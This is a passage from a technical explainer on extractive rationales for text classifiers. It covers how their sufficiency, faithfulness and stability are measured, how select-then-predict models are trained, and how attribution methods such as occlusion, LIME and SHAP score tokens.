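# Extractive rationales for text classification and how to measure their stability

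## What an extractive rationale is and what it means for one to be stable

Text classification is the task of giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, or one of five disease groups for a medical abstract. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, which return a label and a probability but no reason. An extractive rationale is a part of the input text offered as the reason for the label. Its stability is how much it stays the same when someone changes the text in a way that shouldn't matter.

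Take the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", which a sentiment classifier labels positive. A natural rationale is "acting is superb". Before a model reads the sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of the nine words is one token, the rationale amounts to a mask, a list with a 1 for every token in the rationale and a 0 for every other token:

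| The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tokenizers often split a rare word into several pieces, so a mask could include only part of a word. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) avoid this in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* by giving all the pieces of a word the same mask value.

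The term goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). They wanted a short, coherent selection from the text that leads to nearly the same prediction as the whole text. In their running example, a beer gets five stars for its look, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They obtained such phrases from a select-then-predict model, in which a selector passes only the rationale to the predictor (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, 2021).

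Many explanations are not pieces of the input. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and sorted them into highlights (their term for extractive rationales), free-text explanations, and structured explanations such as chains of facts. One of their examples pairs "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" with "A white race dog runs around his yard", labeled as a contradiction. An extractive rationale can select "track" and "yard", but only a free-text explanation can state why they clash, because the text doesn't mention that people don't usually have race tracks in their yards. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) conclude that extractive rationales necessarily fall short on reasoning tasks like this one, though they suit tasks where the evidence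 is in the text. Extractive rationales are also much easier to compare, since a program can check two masks token by token, while comparing free-text explanations requires judging whether they mean the same thing.

Rationales also differ in the unit of text they select. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the text that supports each label. Average document length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI, which consists of sentence pairs, to 4,761 in Evidence Inference, which consists of full reports of clinical trials. The marked rationales are spans of words for the movie reviews and whole sentences for most of the other datasets. A sentence-level rationale for the example above would be the entire example, which explains nothing, but one for a long trial report is quite useful. The unit also affects stability. A sentence-level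 rationale can stay the same while the words in it that drive the prediction change, and when the rationale does change, it changes by a whole sentence of tokens at once.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness

Any subset of the words gives a mask, so we need criteria for a good one. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) lists three that have since become standard. A rationale is sufficient if it supports the prediction on its own, comprehensive if the leftover text does not, and compact if it has few words in few unbroken runs.

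DeYoung and colleagues turned sufficiency and comprehensiveness into scores. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that model m gives to class j for input x, where j is the class the model predicts from the full text. Write r for the rationale and x∖r for the text without it. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full example, 0.20 for "The plot is thin but the", and 0.85 for the rationale "acting is superb" alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.70 and sufficiency 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The sufficiency score is easy to misread because a rationale that suffices perfectly scores zero. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its answer when the rationale was removed.

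Many methods give each token a number instead of a 0 or a 1. For these, the benchmark takes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and averages the results. LIME, for example, estimates each word's weight from how the prediction changes across copies of the text with words deleted. On movie reviews, the tokens it ranked highest scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings.

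These scores are hard to compare between models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, built two linear models with known feature weights so that they could score a perfect explanation of each. Comprehensiveness was 0.75 for the model that spreads its weight over four features and 0.90 for the one that puts most of it on a single feature. With real classifiers on one dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second.

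Compactness takes the form of two caps on the mask z, one on the number of ones and one on the number of switches between 0 and 1:

Σ zᵢ ≤ s and Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| ≤ c

The mask in the table has three ones and one switch. Leaving out "is" would save a word but raise the number of switches to three. Brinner and Zarrieß have a good argument for keeping neighbouring words: "good" means something else after "not", and a reader needs the context even to see that there is no "not".

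A rationale needs to be comprehensive as well as short and sufficient. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* shows why with a toy example. A selector could learn to pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, and the predictor could then infer the label from the word's position. The rationale would be sufficient with only one word. On the example sentence it would look sensible, because the last word happens to be "superb". If its clauses were swapped to give "The acting is superb but the plot is thin", the rationale for the same positive label would be "thin". The comprehensiveness condition rules this trick out because the real evidence is still in the leftover text.

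### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects what the model actually used, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized many researchers for conflating the two. In the example, a classifier might have learned from its training data that reviews containing "but" tend to end positively, and might label the sentence positive for that reason. The faithful rationale would then be "but", which hardly anyone would mark, while "Acting is superb" would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst outcome of all.

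The ERASER benchmark measures plausibility by overlap with human marks, and uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness as proxies for faithfulness. Its results show that a more plausible ranking can score lower on faithfulness. On movie reviews, rankings by attention weights (the weights with which a network mixes information between tokens) matched the human marks better than LIME's rankings did, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But LIME's rankings scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129.

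Neither score measures faithfulness directly, because nobody can directly observe a model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. One weakness of comprehensiveness is that the classifier has to judge text no reviewer would write, such as "The plot is thin but the" in the worked example.

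### Stability

Now suppose someone changes one word, so that the sentence reads "The storyline is thin but the acting is superb". The classifier still predicts positive with about the same confidence, but the rationale is now "thin but the". Anyone who reads both versions sees two different reasons for what is in effect one decision and can't tell which to believe. This is the practical reason to want stable rationales. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) adds that users expect explanations to hold up under minor changes and trust them more when they do.

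Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, make a more theoretical case for stability. They argue that an explanation valid at one input should stay roughly constant for nearby inputs, and that anyone using it to predict the model's behaviour on those inputs needs it to. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the idea to an assumption behind much of the literature, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. They leave open whether the assumption is true, and *ExSum* (2022) gives a counterexample. A decision tree that splits on one feature at its root can send inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature down different branches, which may use entirely different features. Correct explanations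 of the two decisions should then differ, so although stability is worth measuring, more of it is not always better.

For a formula, write z(x) for the mask of text x, and let P be a set of N pairs (x, x′) in which x′ is a changed version of x. Let *a* be the alignment, which carries the mask of x′ back onto the tokens of x, and let *agr* be some measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks with no selected token in common. Stability is the average

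stability = (1/N) Σ agr( z(x), a(z(x′)) )

over the pairs in P, where P contains only pairs that share a correct label and for which the model predicts the same label both times.

One simple choice for *agr* is the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both rationales divided by the number in either. The "storyline" pair then scores 0. If the second rationale had been just "superb", the pair would have scored 1/3. The alignment matters when words move. In "The acting is superb but the plot is thin", the phrase "acting is superb" occupies positions 2 to 4 instead of 7 to 9, so a position-by-position comparison would find no overlap between two identical phrases.

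Both conditions on the pairs exclude changes that *should* move the rationale. If an edit turns "superb" into "wooden", the correct label changes and the rationale should change too. If the correct label stays the same but the model switches to negative, the two rationales support opposite answers, so "plot is thin" is a reasonable rationale for the second. Requiring the same predicted label is still a loose test, since a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 passes it. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) uses a stricter test for images, counting two inputs as similar only if they are close together *and* the model's raw score for the predicted class stays within a set bound. The score bound also works for text, but the distance condition doesn't, because text is discrete and a word can't be perturbed slightly. Work on text therefore relies on edits that should preserve the label.

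Other quantities have similar names. For example, the Explanation Stability Score in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the similarity of attribution scores over pairs of inputs with the same label. Such a pair can be two unrelated positive reviews, one praising the acting and the other the music, whose rationales can reasonably differ. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence of a problem than a low value of the average above.

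### Neighbouring quantities

A stable prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for small changes to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would disturb the explanation of an image classifier's output. The classifier named the same breed before and after, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the explanations looked very different. The formula above drops pairs where the prediction changes, so a stability score should be reported with the share of dropped pairs. Otherwise, a model that changes its answer on half of all rewordings can still look very stable because the score covers only the other half.

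Plausibility is how well a rationale agrees with human annotations, and it can be low even when stability is perfect. For example, a method that always selects the first three words of a text will select the same positions after one-for-one synonym swaps, but its selections match what people would mark only by luck. Measuring stability requires no human annotations, which is convenient because annotators do not fully agree with each other. DeYoung and colleagues report agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, of 0.62 on BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages), 0.71 on movie reviews and 0.85 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

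Stability is most easily confused with agreement between different explanation methods on one unchanged input. Such methods often disagree, and 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reported encountering this in their day-to-day work. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods and found an average Jaccard index of 0.27. For an abstract in the catch-all "general" category, no token appeared in all five lists. They describe some of these results as "explanatory stability", but they did not reword any abstracts, and one abstract per category is weak evidence for differences between categories.

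Methods can disagree because they compute different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that agreement would be strange in that case, and uses "instability" only for a single method that orders the features differently from run to run under the same settings. Two methods would both be stable if each returned the same rationale for every rewording of a review, even if one always returned "acting is superb" and the other "thin but".

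## Getting rationales from a model trained to select them

One way to get rationales is to train a classifier that must produce them to make a prediction. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the rationale, so we know exactly which words it used as input. The hard part is training the selector, because the training data usually contain labels but no marked rationales.

### The original model

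Lei and colleagues worked with beer reviews that carry separate star ratings for look, smell and palate, and trained one model for each. Training on a review takes four steps:

1. The selector, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, gives each token a probability of being selected.
2. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask.
3. The predictor receives only the tokens with a 1 and outputs a rating between 0 and 1.
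4. A cost function compares this rating with the reviewer's, and the training algorithm adjusts both networks to reduce the cost.

In "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the selector might give "superb" a probability of 0.9, "acting" and the "is" after it 0.6 each, "thin" 0.4, "plot" 0.2, and the other four words 0.1 each. If it decides independently whether to include each word, "acting is superb" is the most likely of the 512 possible rationales, but it comes up only about one time in ten.

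The cost of a mask z for a text x with true rating y is

cost(z, x, y) = (predicted rating − y)² + λ₁ Σ zᵢ + λ₂ Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|

The first term is small when the rationale is sufficient. The other two penalize length and breaks, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. In the rationale experiments, λ₂ was twice λ₁, so the penalty for "acting is superb" is 5λ₁, and leaving out "is" would raise it to 8λ₁. Unlike a hard cap, these penalties let a rationale grow if the extra words improve the predicted rating enough.

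Lei and colleagues tested their models on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. The model for look selected 14 percent of the words, and 96.3 percent of those were in sentences about look. The figure for palate was 80.2 percent. Picking the words with the highest attention weights gave 80.6 percent for look and 65.3 percent for palate. This test counts any word in the right sentence as correct, even "the", so it shows that the selector found the right topic but not that it found the right words.

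### Training through a random draw

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Drawing the mask at random prevents this calculation. If the probability of selecting "thin" rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the drawn mask almost always stays the same, and so does the loss. In about one draw in a hundred, "thin" enters the rationale and the loss jumps. Neither case gives a usable slope. The average loss over all possible masks does change smoothly, but a beer review of average length (145 words) has about 4 × 10⁴³ masks, too many to add up.

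Lei and colleagues got round this with the policy gradient, also called REINFORCE. It rests on the identity

∇ E[cost(z)] = E[cost(z) · ∇ log p(z | x)]

where E is the average over masks drawn from the selector and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters. A few drawn masks are enough to estimate the right-hand side. Training then lowers the probability of costly masks more than that of cheap ones.

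The estimate is noisy because it uses a few masks to represent an enormous number. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained the model with five random seeds (the starting points for a program's random numbers) on SST, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Its F1 score for classification, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.49, about what guessing would give, to 0.83.

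This noise affects training more than use. As Guerreiro and Martins (2021) note in *SPECTRA*, most of these methods stop sampling at test time, so a finished model returns the same rationale every time it is given the same text. But a second training run can produce a model that selects different words. A stability score from one trained model is therefore evidence about the method only if other training runs produce similar scores.

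Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with a number between 0 and 1 that often lands exactly on 0 or 1. They start from a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b, that the selector sets for each token. They stretch it so that it runs from l, slightly below 0, to r, slightly above 1. Then they clip it, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. If u is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the mask value z is

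k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l)k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

With a = b = 0.5 and a stretch from −0.1 to 1.1, z is exactly 0 about 16 percent of the time and exactly 1 about 21 percent of the time. All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on the network. For any given u, a small change in a or b changes z smoothly unless z has been clipped, so gradient descent can train the network.

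The expected number of selected tokens also has an exact formula here, so Bastings and colleagues could train the model to select a set share of the text. Their algorithm adjusts the weight of the length penalty during training until the average selection meets the target. For the look aspect, the model met its target of 13 percent, and 98.1 percent of the selected words lay in the marked sentences, against 94.8 percent for their own version of the original model. At test time each token's mask value is 0, 1 or a fraction in between, whichever outcome is most likely. Anyone comparing two masks has to decide whether a fraction counts as selected. Zheng and colleagues count every value above zero as selected.

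Guerreiro and Martins found that this method classified more consistently than the other sampling methods, but its rationales varied widely between random seeds. Over five seeds on beer reviews, the rationales' overlap with human marks ranged from 0.00 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. With some seeds, the trained model selected nothing.

Gumbel-softmax also moves the randomness outside the network. The selector gives each token two raw scores, a₁ for selecting it and a₀ for leaving it out. Training adds random noise g to each, divides by a temperature τ, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. The share for selecting is

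s = exp((a₁ + g₁)/τ) / [exp((a₀ + g₀)/τ) + exp((a₁ + g₁)/τ)]

If the noisy score for selecting is 1 higher than the noisy score for not selecting, s is 0.55 at a temperature τ of 5 and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which introduced the method, shows that the shares become ordinary yes-or-no draws as τ approaches 0 and become uniform as τ grows.

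High temperatures give steadier gradients and low ones give mask values closer to 0 or 1, so Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, lower τ from 5 to 0.1 during training. They also round s to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives the text, and compute the gradient as if they hadn't rounded. This makes the gradient approximate, but ensures that each word is either fully kept or fully removed. Gumbel-softmax is now the standard choice, although results still differ between runs. In Guerreiro and Martins's comparison, a model trained this way scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on hotel reviews, depending on the seed.

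Another way to control length is to rank the candidates and keep the top k. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) does this with whole sentences. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) summarizes the objective as finding a rationale that carries as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. A tunable setting controls how sparse the mask is. Training still relies on random draws, and the ranking can also make the rationale unstable. If the sentences ranked k and k + 1 have almost equal scores, a tiny change in either score can replace one whole sentence with another.

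### Selection without random draws

Guerreiro and Martins removed the sampling altogether. In their method, SPECTRA, the selector gives each token a score sᵢ, and the rationale is the mask that maximizes

Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ rᵢzᵢzᵢ₊₁, subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ B

Here rᵢ is a bonus for selecting two neighbouring tokens and B is a budget, set as a percentage of the text. Suppose "acting", "is" and "superb" score 1.0, −0.2 and 2.0, and each neighbouring pair earns 0.5. Selecting all three totals 3.8, while selecting just "acting" and "superb" totals 3.0, so the rationale includes "is" despite its negative score.

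Choosing only the best mask would block the gradient, just as drawing one at random does. SPECTRA therefore lets mask values be fractions and subtracts half the sum of their squares from the total score. Niculae and Martins (2020) had shown in *LP-SparseMAP* how to compute gradients through this kind of optimization. The solution tends to contain many exact zeros, so it still looks much like a mask.

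Over five seeds on hotel reviews, SPECTRA's classification scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.92, while the policy-gradient model's ranged from 0.62 to 0.69 when it kept its top-ranked tokens. On beer reviews, the overlap between SPECTRA's rationales and human marks ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, compared with 0.00 to 0.90 for the model with stretched variables. But the model with stretched variables matched the human marks better on hotel reviews, averaging 0.52 against SPECTRA's 0.37.

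Limiting rationale length with a budget seems to matter as much as avoiding sampling. Guerreiro and Martins also tested a form of attention that doesn't use sampling but can't control rationale length. On SST, its average rationale covered 14 percent of the text with one seed and all of it with another.

Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, trains the two parts separately. It first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and uses its attention weights or gradients to score each token's importance. It then selects either the k highest-scoring tokens or the contiguous span of k tokens with the highest total score, and trains a second classifier on only the selected tokens. Because selection is finished before the second classifier's training begins, no gradient has to pass through the selection step.

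FRESH lost little accuracy on long texts. On film reviews, it scored 0.94 using 30 percent of the words, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read the full text. It lost more on the short sentences of SST, scoring 0.81 with 20 percent of the words, compared with 0.90 for the full text. But its SST scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82 across seeds, while the policy-gradient model's ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

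Jain and colleagues call these rationales faithful by construction, because the second classifier receives no other input. This holds even if the importance scores misrepresent the first classifier. They acknowledge that the method can't explain why a particular snippet was selected. Whether the same snippet is selected after the text is reworded depends only on the first classifier and its importance scores.

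They also asked people to guess the label of a film review from a rationale. People were right 92 percent of the time with FRESH's unbroken spans, and 84 percent of the time with spans chosen at random. In reviews this long, almost any passage reveals the label, so a correct prediction from the rationale is weak evidence that the selector chose well.

### Fixed and variable lengths

The methods differ in how far they control the length of a rationale:

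| Method | Random draws in training | Length of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Yes | Varies; a penalty discourages long rationales |
| Stretched variables | Yes | Varies between texts; the average aims at a set share |
| Gumbel-softmax | Yes | Usually varies; a penalty pulls it towards a set share |
| Top-k with information bottleneck | Yes | Fixed |
| SPECTRA | No | Capped at a set share |
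| FRESH | No | Fixed at a set share |

Rationale length affects any later comparison of two masks. If every rationale has three tokens, replacing one token gives a Jaccard index of 2/4, or 0.5. If length can vary, a rationale that keeps all three tokens and adds three more also scores 0.5, even though it has lost none of the original evidence.

A fixed share causes a smaller problem when a rewording changes the length of the text. A model that selects 20 percent of the tokens picks four from a 20-token text and five from a 25-token paraphrase. Even if those five include all four original tokens, the Jaccard index can't exceed 0.8.

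A change of method can also be easy to miss in published results. Jain and colleagues found that both the policy-gradient model and the stretched variables tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they cut the rationales to a fixed length at test time. Guerreiro and Martins did the same with the policy-gradient and Gumbel-softmax models. Without this step, a model that always selects the whole text would get a perfect stability score. Anyone reporting stability should therefore give the average rationale length and say whether the rationales were cut to reach it.

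### How selection fails

A selector can also return rationales of a sensible length that have little to do with the evidence. Training rewards the two networks jointly for getting the label right, so any pattern in the selection that conveys the label can earn the reward. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls this degeneration. The selector in the earlier example, which picks the first word of negative texts and the last word of positive ones, is an extreme case.

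To look for degeneration, the same paper trained the model of Lei and colleagues on reviews of the look of beers, with penalties for selecting more than 20 percent of the words or more than three separate pieces. The selector tended to pick colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most comments on look begin with the colour, so the selector may have been using the position of the words rather than the opinion in the review. This evidence is only suggestive, since a beer's colour can also be a reason for its rating.

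Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, argue that if the rationale is what matters, a classifier should process it much as it processes the full text. To prevent degeneration, they therefore penalize the predictor when its internal features for rationales differ statistically from those for full texts, and when its output probabilities differ from those of a classifier trained on full texts. With about 8 percent of the words selected, overlap with human marks for look reached an F1 of 48.6 out of 100, up from 8.1 for the original model. Not all of this gain comes from the penalties, because the model they built on also gives its selector the true label.

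Zheng and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental. A selector could internally run an ordinary classifier on the full text, then mark the first word if the answer is positive or the first two words if it is negative. The predictor would only have to count the words. For the example sentence, the rationale would be "The". The combined model would be as accurate as the ordinary classifier, because that classifier makes every decision, but the rationales would not explain any of those decisions.

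A rationale consisting only of "The" is obviously uninformative, but the selector can signal its answer in less obvious ways. Suppose the selector has an internal classifier and marks the three most positive words when the classifier predicts "positive", and the three most negative when it predicts "negative". These rationales look reasonable, but the hidden classifier still makes the decision. One could train a single network to imitate both the classifier and the marking rule, and nothing in the finished model would look unusual. Requiring comprehensive rationales doesn't prevent this, because the selector can include all the real evidence and add the signal to it.

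I think this argument refutes the claim that a select-then-predict design is enough to make a model interpretable. But it shows only that such codes are possible, not that training produces them. The experiments in the same paper measure how often the selection changes when a near-synonym replaces one word, which is a separate question.

### What a predictor can learn from random fragments

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that predictors pick up on patterns unrelated to the evidence for a label. Using beer reviews labeled positive or negative for smell, the researchers trained a selector on the length and contiguity penalties alone, with no reward for correct predictions, so it picked an essentially random 10 percent of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training data, close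 to that of a predictor trained on the full text.

To check whether the fragments contained enough sentiment to predict the label, as random passages of film reviews do, Liu, Niu and colleagues gave them to the predictor trained on full texts. It scored about 58 percent, not much better than guessing, so the first predictor must have used something other than ordinary signs of sentiment.

Their explanation is that the selector itself can create a correlation. Write T for a pattern that is equally common in positive and negative reviews, such as a full stop, and g for the selector. In the original data P(Y | T) = P(Y), so the pattern does not help predict the label Y. But the predictor sees only selected text, so it learns from P(Y | T, g) instead. If the selector happens to pick full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop in the rationale as a sign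 of a positive label. Its feedback then trains the selector to pick even more full stops from positive reviews. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, the whole rationale for a positive review was a single full stop.

The 95 percent figure calls for some caution because the predictor did much worse on reviews outside the training data. It probably succeeded partly by memorizing individual fragments, which doesn't require a code shared with the selector.

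A second experiment tests for the shared code more directly. Liu, Niu and colleagues added an attacker, a second selector that picks tokens from the unchanged text to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review to get a positive prediction. The attacker had a high success rate against the standard model on all three beer datasets.

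Their remedy, A2I, uses the attacker during training and alternates between two steps. The first trains the attacker to flip the predictor's answers. The second trains the selector and predictor as usual, with an extra term that pushes the predictor towards 50:50 on whatever the attacker picked, so a full stop chosen by the attacker no longer counts as evidence. After this training, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50 percent, which is about chance level.

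One objection is that many reviews contain real evidence for both sides. In "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", an attacker looking for a negative answer could pick "plot is thin", and the predictor would then learn to treat real criticism as noise. Liu, Niu and colleagues reply that negative phrases are at least as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. The predictor's target for "negative" is 1 when the selector picks "plot is thin" from a negative review and 0.5 when the attacker picks it from a positive one. Even if both happen equally often, the average target is 0.75, so the phrase still counts as negative. Their argument assumes that the selector has already found the real evidence.

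A2I improved overlap with human marks in all nine comparisons with the standard model on beer reviews. The gains ranged from 0.9 points (58.8 to 59.7, for palate with 20 percent of the words selected) to 9.0 points (48.8 to 57.8, for look with 10 percent). On hotel reviews rated for service, overlap rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while classification accuracy fell from 97.5 to 97.0 percent, so accuracy did not reflect the improvement in the rationales.

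All the text experiments used a single random seed. These models vary enough between runs that the smallest gains could be chance, but the gains are consistently in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the method's overall improvement. Overlap with human marks measures plausibility, and the paper did not test whether the rationales stay consistent when the text is reworded.

### Recent work on training

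In *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (2025), Liu, Deng and colleagues trace poor rationales to the training objective itself. The usual objective is cross-entropy, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true labels. For a rationale Z, label Y and prediction Ŷ, it splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + D(P(Y | Z) ‖ P(Ŷ | Z))

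H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale is known, so it is low when the rationale is informative. D measures how poorly the predictor has learned to use rationales like Z. The selector should minimize only H(Y | Z), but it is trained on the sum of the two.

Suppose the selector has converged on rationales with H = 0.3, and training on them has reduced the predictor's error D to 0.1. Better rationales exist with H = 0.1, but the predictor has rarely been trained on them, and its error there is 0.6. The sum H + D is 0.4 for the current rationales and 0.7 for the better ones, so the selector keeps choosing the worse ones. The predictor then trains even less on the better ones.

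Their experiments fit this account. After about 100 passes through the beer appearance data, the masks changed by only about 4 percent between training steps, or roughly two tokens in a text of 256. The rationales had stopped improving by then, while accuracy on the training data kept rising. On hotel reviews, the predictor was sometimes much less accurate with the human-marked rationales than with the selector's own choices. The 4 percent figure shows that one run had settled, but it doesn't measure stability in the sense used here, because another run might settle on different words.

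Liu, Deng and colleagues tried training the predictor on random masks, which would give it equal practice with every part of the text, but the model did not work at all. Human-marked rationales make up only about 18 percent of these texts, so most of the text a random mask keeps is irrelevant. This failure seems to conflict with the 95 percent that the other 2025 paper reported for random fragments. A possible explanation is that the failed attempt drew new masks on every pass, which would have left the predictor with no fixed fragments to memorize.

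As a compromise, they switch off each selected token with a probability of 0.3 during training and switch on an equal number of unselected tokens at random. For example, "Acting is superb" might become "plot … is superb". This trains the predictor on masks close to the selector's choice but not on useless ones. Overlap with human marks rose from 66.5 to 72.0 for look and from 51.2 to 59.9 for palate, but only from 46.8 to 48.0 for hotel service. The predictor's output also changed less sharply when its input changed. That might help stability, but the perturbation changes only the mask, not the text, so the selector isn't trained on reworded inputs.

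The baseline in these comparisons is unreliable. With about 15 percent of the words selected, the original method scores 66.5 for look in this paper but 12.3 in the figures that Huang and colleagues cite. Implementations and data preparation differ between papers, so a gain of a few points over "the original model" means little outside the paper that reports it.

A related difficulty is that the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, while the predictor needs good rationales to become competent. The problem is worst for small networks, so Dai and Goebel first train a large select-then-predict model and then train a smaller one to imitate it. The small model's selector learns to match the large model's selection probability for every token, and its predictor learns to match the large model's class probabilities. Both also learn from the true labels.

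They tested this on IMDB film reviews with a target of 10 percent of the tokens, using ten seeds for each model. The accuracy of the smallest model rose from 86.3 to 89.2 percent, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.5 to 0.2 points. The same network trained on full reviews was less accurate, at 87.7 percent.

Dai and Goebel judge rationales only by the accuracy they allow at a given length. They reject overlap with human marks because a model may have learned something real that people would not mark, such as a hospital's name that predicts a diagnosis in biased data. This is a fair objection to using plausibility as the only test, but accuracy can't detect a hidden code between selector and predictor. They acknowledge the risk of such codes and suggest that copying a validated teacher restricts them. But if the teacher uses such a code, the student will learn it too.

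Learning from a teacher should also make different students' rationales more similar, but the paper reports only how much accuracy and rationale length vary. Any such similarity would be partly due to the set-up, because all the students in an experiment learned from a single training run of the teacher.

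## Getting rationales from an ordinary classifier or a language model

Most text classifiers have no selector. To get a rationale from one, a researcher can score the input tokens and keep the highest-scoring ones, or search for a mask that preserves the prediction. If the classifier is a language model, the researcher can also ask it to quote the words that support its answer. These methods don't require retraining the classifier or change its accuracy. But the classifier reads the whole text before it answers, so unlike a select-then-predict model, it doesn't guarantee that the prediction came from the selected words.

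### Attribution scores

An attribution score measures how much one token contributed to a prediction. Gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP are the best-known ways to calculate it.

A neural network represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. Gradient methods use the gradient of the output with respect to that vector, which describes how the output would respond to a slight change in it. The simplest common score, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the embedding entry by entry and adds up the products. This score can miss important tokens. Suppose an output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, even though the output would drop to 0 if the input were 0. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input, such as all zeros, to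 the real one. In this example, the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

Occlusion removes one token at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and 0.55 without the last word, "superb" scores 0.35. The method is easy to understand, but it underrates evidence that appears twice. In "superb acting and a superb script", removing either "superb" leaves the other in place, so both might score close to zero.

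LIME also deletes words, but in many random combinations instead of one at a time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from which words are present, and uses each word's weight as its score. Because the deletions are random, the scores vary somewhat from run to run.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. One way to estimate them is to start with an empty text, add the words in a random order, and record how much each word changes the output. A word's score is its average change over many orders. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.5 for "not", 0.8 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". "Good" adds 0.3 if it comes first and subtracts 0.4 if it comes second, so it scores −0.05. "Not" changes nothing if it comes first and subtracts 0.7 if it comes second, so it scores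 −0.35. The two scores add up to −0.4, the difference between the outputs for "not good" and the empty text. A nine-word sentence has 362,880 orders, so in practice the method samples some of them.

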